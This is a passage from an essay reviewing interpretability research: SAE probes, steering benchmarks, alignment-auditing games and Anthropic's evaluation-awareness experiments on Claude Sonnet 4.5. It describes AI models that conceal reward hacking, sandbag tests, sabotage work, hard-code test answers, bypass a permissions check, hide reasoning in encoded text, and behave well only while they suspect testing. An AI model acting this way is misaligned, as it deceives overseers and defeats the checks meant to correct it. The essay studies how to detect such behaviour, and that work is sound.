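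Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make interpretability look better than it is. Their main SAE probes read only the last token of a text (roughly, its last word) and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the share rose to 19.6 per cent on a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once the team added a plain probe that could also draw on the whole text. In a blog post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describe a recurring pattern in which they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and the advantage disappeared after they had worked on the baseline.

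The same thing happened with flaws in datasets. An SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text led the team to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. The team then found that a plain probe trained on the faulty labels could also pick out mislabelled sentences, although the SAE feature classified those sentences considerably more accurately.

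Later work has mostly confirmed these results. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats earlier SAEs on a popular benchmark but is only marginally better on the 113 datasets. By contrast, Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat plain ones on safety-related tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that this needn't contradict the negative findings, because the studies differed in how they combined information across a text, which features and classifiers they used, and which baseline they chose. This is fair, but Gallifant's baseline read only one token, and the same weakness had inflated the SAE probes' success in the larger study.

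### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Marks's rule should apply to changing a behaviour as well as detecting it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of SAE feature labels and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. An example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

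In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present ($c$), whether the reply followed the instruction ($i$), and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A reply that scores 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for the concept gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't do well by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignoring the question.

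| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
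| Plain linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team placed it before the user's own. Prompting beat every other method at steering, by a wider margin on the larger model. Of the methods that work on activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came close to fine-tuning.

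The plain probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be nearly useless for controlling it. The SAE's poor detection score seems to have been largely due to its feature labels. When the team ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose a feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, although steering did not improve. Detection was also fairly easy on these texts, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914.

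In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. They replaced the public labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. If a feature fired often on posts tagged "baseball" and seldom on others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept only the best matches, filtered them by a measure of how strongly each feature affects the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, the features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Leaving out the filter made only a modest difference, so the features they had picked for a correlation with tags also had the effects their labels suggested.

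This result weakens the case against SAE features as a research tool, but it hardly affects the practical comparison. Prompting still did better. It also scored higher on the new concepts than on Wu's, possibly because the new ones were simpler. LoRA was scored only on Wu's concepts, so it might have improved too. The feature method also needs labelled data, which removes much of the appeal of a tool meant to find concepts without it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

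AxBench also suggests that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. This might matter to a scientist studying a model's internals, but it shouldn't matter to the company, because its chatbot has had that training too. The company could start by telling the chatbot to mention the most serious flaw in every plan. AxBench doesn't show that this would work, since adding a topic to a reply is different from removing a bad habit, but the company could test it in an afternoon.

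### Using activations without understanding them

The best-performing methods in the detection experiments were mostly plain probes. Although probes work on a model's activations, Marks counts their success against interpretability because he reserves that term for techniques that rely on a person's understanding of what the model computes. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, he argues that a probe used only as a classifier, without any use of the direction it finds, should count as a baseline.

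The company can validate such a probe by measuring its error rates. Suppose it trains one to detect flattery and tests it on 1,000 flattering replies held out of the training data. If the probe catches 900 of them, its detection rate is 90 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The staff would measure false alarms on candid replies in the same way. They don't need ablations or swaps, and they don't have to decide whether the probe's direction stands for "the user made this" or "somebody worked hard on this", because they make no claim about what it stands for. The result holds for replies like the ones they tested, as it would for a spam filter.

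Access to activations can make monitoring much cheaper. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares probes with language models as monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, whereas a second language model has to process every prompt again. The best probes made about as few errors as monitors based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a language model to check the roughly 8 per cent of prompts where the probe's classification was least certain reduced errors further, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

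Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the team had to design new probes. Even the improved versions did little to stop attackers who adapt to them. But these are familiar problems for any classifier, and the team found them by testing the probes on other kinds of prompts.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a probe that detects wrong answers to financial questions. It helps most when the model seems confident, because the probabilities of the model's words then give little sign of an error. The experiments tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions with numerical answers, and they didn't compare the probe with a method that reads the model's reasoning. A bank could only use the probe on a model it runs itself, because the probe needs the model's activations.

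Someone who wants to do more than classify may accept lower accuracy to get a probe they can read. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that a probe on SAE features was less accurate at detecting sycophancy than one on the raw activations. However, the SAE probe had a few very large weights, while the other had thousands of small ones, so the SAE probe was better for finding neurons to correct. This trade-off may not be permanent, since *GateWatch* (2026) describes monitors built from small logical circuits that people can read, one of which reached 95.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.4 per cent for an SAE probe. Both methods are readable, though, so the comparison doesn't show that a monitor can be made readable without losing accuracy.

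### Whether interpretability had a chance

Marks thinks the DeepMind experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He expects that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a plain one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thinks this might have been true, but nobody had a strong reason to expect it. He was disappointed that researchers kept choosing applications where interpretability had little realistic chance of helping.

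Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, replied that several failures together had changed his mind, including the known defects of SAEs and the scarcity of convincing successes. He also thought that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they can't do it and a plain probe can. He would have been content with a score slightly below the probe's. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

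Another reader took Marks's side with a more technical argument. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack, and they lose some. If researchers have clean labelled data for a concept, a linear probe is close to ideal for finding it. The model might also use a slightly different concept from the labelled one. An SAE that had found the model's own version of "harmful" could then describe the model accurately and still perform worse than a probe trained on the human version.

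This is a good objection to treating the probing scores as a measure of faithfulness. It would fully explain the results if SAEs found the model's own concepts, but experiments with artificial data suggest that they often don't. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from a known list of features, so SAEs can be scored against the true features rather than people's labels. The best SAE scored about 0.88 on F1, which combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Plain probes trained on the most common features averaged 0.974. In another artificial setting, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Real models may not have such a tidy list of features, but if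 SAEs miss most of the features when there is one, the choice of task can't explain all their failures.

Marks also accepts that when an obvious method outperforms SAEs, people should lower their estimate of how often any kind of interpretability is needed, not just their opinion of SAEs. The DeepMind team tested on unfamiliar prompts because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there, and Smith and colleagues admit that they are now less sure whether even an ideal SAE would win. The claim that interpretability had no chance on this task is easier to make once the result is known, so it is only an excuse unless it comes with tasks, named in advance, on which interpretability should win. Marks names some, mainly cases in which nobody can get data that separates the good behaviour from the bad.

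He also describes a fairer test of probes, in which a person reads the features' labels and removes the ones that shouldn't matter. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly, with a language model ranking the features instead of a person. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on those texts. In the "living room" task, the feature the language model ranked most relevant didn't activate on the phrase in French.

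## Interpretability as an aid to predicting and auditing behaviour

The researchers in the probing and steering experiments knew which concept they were looking for, so they could label examples of it. An auditor checking a model before release often doesn't know what to look for, and can't label examples of a bad behaviour that nobody has imagined. Such audits are closer to the cases in which Marks expects interpretability to outperform the alternatives.

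### Finding a flaw and confirming it

Suppose the chatbot flatters users recklessly when they describe a theory about their illness and add that a doctor has dismissed it. Let $q$ be the share of conversations like this and $r$ the chance that the chatbot misbehaves in one of them. Staff who sample conversations at random see the flaw with probability $qr$ each time, so for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once they need about

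$$n \approx \frac{3}{qr}$$

conversations. If $q$ is one in 100,000 and $r$ is one half, they need 600,000. Staff who already suspect that the dismissive doctor matters can write such conversations themselves, and five of them give a 97 per cent chance of seeing the flaw. They would do better to write 20, plus 20 without the doctor for comparison. At the earlier price of a penny per graded conversation, testing the suspicion costs 40p, while the random search costs £6,000.

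An explanation method can therefore be worth having even if nearly all of its suggestions are wrong. If it suggests a hundred triggers and only one is real, the staff can test them all on the chatbot for £40. Because they test the triggers directly, they don't have to validate the explanation. The sceptical argument depends on somebody having to validate it, so it fails for this purpose.

But suspicions have other sources, such as an experienced colleague, or a language model that reads some ordinary conversations and guesses. If a suspicion costs $g$ to produce and $c$ to test, and a share $s$ of suspicions are right, the expected cost of finding a flaw is

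$$\frac{g + c}{s}.$$

Suppose one in 20 of the flaws an interpretability tool flags is real, and each flag costs £5 in computing and staff time, plus 40p to test. Finding a real flaw then costs £108 on average. If a language model's guesses cost 10p each, plus the same 40p to test, and one in 100 is right, finding a flaw costs £50. That is less than half as much, even though the tool is five times as accurate. The tool is the better choice when a flaw is so odd that the language model would never guess it. Its value therefore depends on how often it leads investigators to flaws that they would have missed by prompting and guessing.

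Confirming a suspicion takes this little work only if the staff can reproduce the trigger, and they may be unable to if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them.

### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed measuring auditors' success with an auditing game, in which a red team trains a model organism with a known flaw and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. The model in their study had a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it pursued high training scores by means other than good replies, and it had also been trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective.

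Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. Even if the teams had been equally skilled and had used the same tools, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

Marks and colleagues used some techniques that don't require access to activations. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to conceal information in its assistant replies may reveal it when generating text in another role.

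Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the game with AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

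Anthropic reports that interpretability and the search of the training data were key to winning. This is among the better results for interpretability as a source of suspicions, but the researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents may do worse elsewhere. Searching the training data is closer to what Bob did in the parable about the image service than to what Alice did. Agents also failed on a similar model when their SAE's training texts left out the relevant documents.

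In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests, and running the models wasn't enough to identify them. SAEs and probes looked promising, but researchers explored them only after the game, when they knew the answers. The game had ten model organisms and a single team of auditors, so it couldn't yield a detection rate for any method.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Helped by an automated agent that tested the models' behaviour, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone identified only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The auditor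 found it by reading the most suspicious ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the audit was fairly easy. Still, looking inside the models would have added little here, because the behavioural tests had already produced the evidence and it only needed careful reading.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

To compare tools properly, Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models. They chose 14 flaws, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and excessive praise for Anthropic researchers only. They planted each flaw in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents describing its behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a stricter one.

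The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the flaw, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
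| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the target's reply), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for the technique, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. These purely behavioural tools were the three best overall. Among the interpretability tools, activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions did best, each beating plain chat on eight of the 14 flaws. Neither SAEs nor the logit lens helped much. The logit lens decodes a model's intermediate activations as if they were about to become output words. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported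 flaws they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

The results depended heavily on how the target models had been trained. With the milder secrecy training, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stricter secrecy training, they lowered the rate by three to four points on both kinds of model. The hardest group was the models trained on conversations with the stricter secrecy training, where no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

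SAEs did help the investigator form the right suspicion in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. With plain chat, the investigator discovered this in one run out of 16 on a document-trained model. With an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. However, it succeeded in 15 with text completion or prefilling and a helper, so an auditor who had those tools wouldn't have needed the SAE. On the models that praised only Anthropic researchers, no interpretability tool helped. User persona sampling with a helper succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic when it had to write the user's message.

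The comparison is not entirely fair to the interpretability tools. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to try. The limit of 25,000 tokens also excluded the tools' output, so the helper's work didn't count towards it. Part of the gap may therefore come from how much searching was done and how it was directed.

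Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often failed to use helpful evidence. On models that cheat at programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw. Investigators also misread behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's escalating enthusiasm quite directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. The defence of interpretability relies on this asymmetry, but most of the interpretability tools they tested didn't make it much easier to think of the right hypothesis.

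### How far a planted flaw resembles a natural one

Planted flaws may be easier for auditors to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small part of a model's representations in ways that people can read. If a model has just been trained on 40,000 documents about its own opposition to regulation, that subject may show up in its activations even when nobody has mentioned it. This would help text completion as well as interpretability tools, and both did best on the models trained on documents.

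Planting a flaw can also damage a model and make it harder to investigate. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded a bare "yes" or "no", and in one example a model asked to explain its decision gave no reason. Asking for reasons would look useless on such a model, though it might work well on an undamaged one. They retrained the models with a gentler method that taught them to prefer one answer over another, and the models recovered much of their ordinary ability. The logit lens's ability to reveal the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general ability had recovered most.

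They also planted demographic biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an auditing agent look for them. All three interpretability tools helped expose the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent less successful at finding the age bias. Prompting worked better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

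These experiments offer no simple way to correct for how artificial planted flaws are. An interpretability tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These are only correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but they make it risky to infer a tool's value on ordinary models from its score on one set of model organisms.

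### CHIVE: predicting behaviour nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a project that Marks supervised, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which collects 30 replies from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new replies for each edited version, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. Finally, a judge model scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

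In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function that returns random numbers. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. Its two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies with those names, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

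Karvonen and colleagues call the result of such an investigation an explanation, although it identifies only the part of the prompt that matters and does not describe what the model computes internally. The explanation cost about $1.90 in fees, not counting the cost of running the model under study. So researchers can sometimes use a purely behavioural method to find out why a model does something, as well as how often, for very little money.

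They turned each experiment into a claim for a predictor to judge: that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, counted it as false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out the rest. With 30 replies to each version, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 points, so this gap prevents most of the wrong labels that noise would cause. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. After the team removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't replicate, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

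The predictor was an AI agent that read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In every condition except the baseline, it could also consult one tool up to five times. Depending on the condition, it could question an activation oracle, get a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens, or see the 15 strongest SAE features at each of those tokens. The table gives each predictor's AUC.

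| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The team got the same result for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but nothing helped. The result surprised them because they had picked tools that had each worked in earlier auditing games.

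### Why the tools did not help

The autoencoder changed the predictor's verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones, leaving it about two percentage points less accurate overall.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what is present without relating one thing to another. Each claim in this test is that some feature of the prompt causes some behaviour. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. A judge model found the causal connection explicitly stated in the autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints of a connection appeared for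 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, so they were somewhat informative, but adding them to the predictor's own estimates raised the AUC by only 0.001.

Sometimes the autoencoder's output misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name independently and that changing the default wouldn't affect the lookup. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had correctly identified the default as the source of the name.

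In other cases, the autoencoder's descriptions helped correct the predictor. For example, Gemma had wrongly explained an odd expression in some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor at first assumed that the surrounding code had prompted this answer. But the descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation at every word of Gemma's explanation and never mentioned decompilers. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the surrounding code.

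The same kinds of tool may do better on planted flaws because the relevant concept is missing from the conversation. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a particular word secret. An auditor can look for the word among concepts that are active as the model starts its reply but that nobody has mentioned. This doesn't work for Gemma's mistake about random numbers, because its cause was in the prompt.

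The choice of test cases therefore matters a lot. CHIVE selects behaviour whose cause can be removed by editing the prompt, and reading the conversation is most informative in such cases. AuditBench selects flaws caused by recent training on a narrow subject, where the activations may be unusually revealing. A natural flaw caused by bad training data might fall between the two. Neither experiment measures how well interpretability tools find unknown flaws that arose naturally, which is the task auditors face.

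### Can a language model guess as well?

Karvonen and colleagues also question whether investigators need interpretability to form suspicions at all. They took four cases in which the inventors of the natural language autoencoder had used it to find the cause of odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models had the right cause among their first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten.

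They expect that a leading model could find a roughly correct explanation for almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If each guess can be tested by editing the prompt and collecting 30 replies, checking 100 guesses takes 3,000 replies, which cost £30 at a penny each. But four cases are not many, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have unintentionally hinted at them.

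This seems to contradict Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that thinking of the right hypothesis was the hard part. Their investigator, however, didn't know what the flaw was, whereas Opus was given a description of the behaviour and only had to guess its cause. Once somebody has noticed that the chatbot flatters users who have unusual theories about their health, a language model can suggest a dozen reasons, but noticing it is harder. Karvonen and colleagues accept that interpretability tools may help people notice such behaviour, for instance by scanning many conversations for unusual activations.

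The experiments may be more useful than the tools for teaching a model to predict behaviour. After the team trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own replies, it was about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversations. A different model did equally well after training on the same claims about Qwen, so Qwen had apparently learned how it tends to behave and wasn't using information from its own internals. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how the pipeline was later used on Qwen3.6-27B to produce about 5,000 more prompt edits as data.

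### What CHIVE implies for system cards

Anyone who can run Gemma could have answered the questions in this test by making the edit and counting the replies. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a good score would not be useful in itself. They defend the test as a proxy task, because researchers can score a tool only on questions whose answers they can check. This is the original dilemma again, and they respond by assuming that a tool that fails on easy questions is unlikely to be reliable on hard ones.

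The predictor could read activations but not change them, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment and made the task trivial. The results therefore don't count against interventions, which provide the strongest evidence about what causes a model's behaviour. The results also don't show whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

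Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their result means for this practice in a blog post accompanying the paper. They point out that the behaviour in system cards, such as writing code to fool a grader, tends to be more sophisticated than a coding mistake. A model may represent such behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for a tool to detect. System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed rather than about what would have happened under other conditions.

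But a claim about belief often implies one about causes. According to one system card, a model that bypassed a permissions check viewed this as a legitimate strategy. Readers will find this reassuring only if they take it to mean that the model wouldn't have bypassed the check if it had thought this was wrong. CHIVE tests claims of that form, and the tools didn't help with them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that, until tools do better, causal claims based on their output "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They would prefer such claims to be confirmed by changing the prompt or the activations, though they admit that designing an experiment that changes only the supposed cause is often difficult.

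They still value the tools for providing evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. However, they note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the tool revealed that the model was fooling its grader or merely repeated what was already obvious from the model's written reasoning. The developer could easily add the baseline by giving the transcript to another model and asking it to explain what happened, before showing anyone the tool's output.

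## Questions that behavioural tests cannot settle

Marks thinks practical interpretability should aim at questions that, unlike CHIVE's, can't be settled by running the model and counting its replies. He looks for what he calls structural obstructions, cases where either the relevant inputs or a way to judge the outputs is missing and more effort won't easily supply it.

### Outputs that nobody can judge

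Suppose a model writes a long program that passes its tests by cheating, in a way too subtle for the reviewers to spot. However many inputs and outputs they collect, they can't label the outputs, so they can't train a classifier on them or train the model to stop. Marks points out that this alone gives no reason to expect interpretability to help. The model must also know something the reviewers don't, such as that it cheated, and withhold it when asked. A lie detector that works on activations might then be useful. The reviewers would ask the model to state that its program contains no cheats, and use the detector to estimate whether the model believes this.

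In one example of flattery, a user tells a chatbot an old pun about atoms, and the chatbot praises it. The chatbot's written reasoning looks like gibberish but is English with every letter shifted by 13 places. In the decoded text, the chatbot calls the pun stale and plans to make the user feel good. Future models might reason in a form that is much harder to decode, and a reviewer who saw only the friendly reply would have little reason to object.

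A secret extracted from a model can also be hard to confirm. Whoever extracted it may have no independent way to check it, and the model may have confessed to something it doesn't believe, whereas someone who tricks a model into giving forbidden instructions can usually tell that the trick has worked. Marks adds that in all the research he knew of on classifying statements as true or false, asking the model with a well-chosen prompt would have been a very strong baseline. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about lie detection in cases where asking fails.

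### Inputs that nobody can get

Marks's example of missing inputs is a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. All the X-rays that show pneumonia come from hospital A, and all the others come from hospital B. The classifier learns to recognise the hospital. If the developers hold back some of the X-rays as a test, it gets every one right, and it would then miss every case of pneumonia at hospital B. To find this out from its behaviour, they would need X-rays that separate the disease from the hospital, which might mean paying to move sick patients. (A real hospital has patients with and without pneumonia, so this is an extreme version of the problem, but a weaker correlation can also mislead a classifier.)

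In 2024, Marks and colleagues tested a remedy called SHIFT on short biographies of professors and nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that used a small language model's activations learned mostly to detect gender. Without any biographies of male nurses or female professors, the team used SAEs to list the features that influenced the classifier, looked at what each one responded to, and deleted those that concerned gender.

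They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of biographies, where guessing the profession from gender alone would be right half the time. Removing the gender features raised its accuracy from about 62 per cent to about 88, and retraining it with those features removed raised it to about 93. A classifier trained on balanced data did no better.

This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation helping in a way that more labels of the same kind could not. But the task was favourable, because anyone can see that gender shouldn't decide whether somebody is a nurse. Someone reading the features of an X-ray classifier may not know which ones a radiologist would accept. Deleting the names and pronouns from the biographies before training is also an obvious baseline. The team knew that SHIFT had worked because they had a balanced test set, which a developer with the original problem would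 not have.

### Two models that pass every available test

In the extreme case, two models behave identically on every input that anyone can construct. One is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended. The other has different goals and behaves well only until it is certain that nobody can stop it. For example, it might wait until somebody shows it the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. It could treat them as evidence that it is running in the far future and not in a test. Testers can't fake this evidence, because the model can check the factors by multiplying them.

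The two models differ in behaviour, but only on inputs the testers don't have. If the models behaved identically on every possible input, Marks would see no reason to prefer one. He thinks people who say they care how a network works are usually worried about something it might do later.

The models may differ internally, however. The second would be considering whether it is being tested, and its good behaviour would depend on the answer. Marks's evidence that researchers can detect such differences comes from the auditing game, where internal methods could reveal that a model's seemingly unrelated habits had a common cause. He admits that behavioural techniques could also win the game.

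He also describes a way to use an intervention in place of the missing input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has an opportunity to escape the laboratory's control and believes the opportunity is real. Testers can write inputs that offer an opportunity but look fake, or find realistic inputs that offer none. So they could take an input with a fake opportunity and change the model's activations until it treats the situation as real. Anthropic tried something close to this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025.

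### Claude Sonnet 4.5

During training, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more and more often that it was probably being tested. After saying this, models rarely do anything harmful. Excluding these conversations and counting the misbehaviour in the rest works only if the model always mentions its suspicions. Anthropic therefore tried to find out whether unspoken evaluation awareness was affecting the results, as its *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 describes.

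The team first compared an early version of the model with the final one. They trained an SAE on one version, checked that it worked on others, and looked for the features whose activity on test scenarios had increased most. Several of these features concerned fakery, responding to false or suspicious content, fiction, or text that seemed machine-written. Another responded to discussions of AI safety. For one set of scenarios, the team measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so the features couldn't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

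They then tried to suppress the awareness. They collected 14 directions, of which ten were SAE features and four were differences in activations between two prompts. To get one of these four, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". While the model worked, they steered it away from one direction at a time.

Their main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour from a model. In one, the model works for a company that has been passing proprietary techniques to students, and it has a chance to delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any scenario, and its output noted that the scenario looked like a test in more than 80 per cent of them.

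| Condition, on 100 honeypots | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 without steering | 0% |
| Steered away from a direction linked to evaluation awareness | mostly 0% or 1–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Steered away from a random SAE feature (ten tried) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, without steering | about 11% |

All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test. The team used random features as a control, to check whether any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave. If the team ran all ten random features on every honeypot, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, so general disruption is unlikely to explain a rate of 8 per cent. The control is weaker for the four directions derived from prompts, because the team matched the random features to the strength of the other SAE features and scaled the prompt-derived directions separately.

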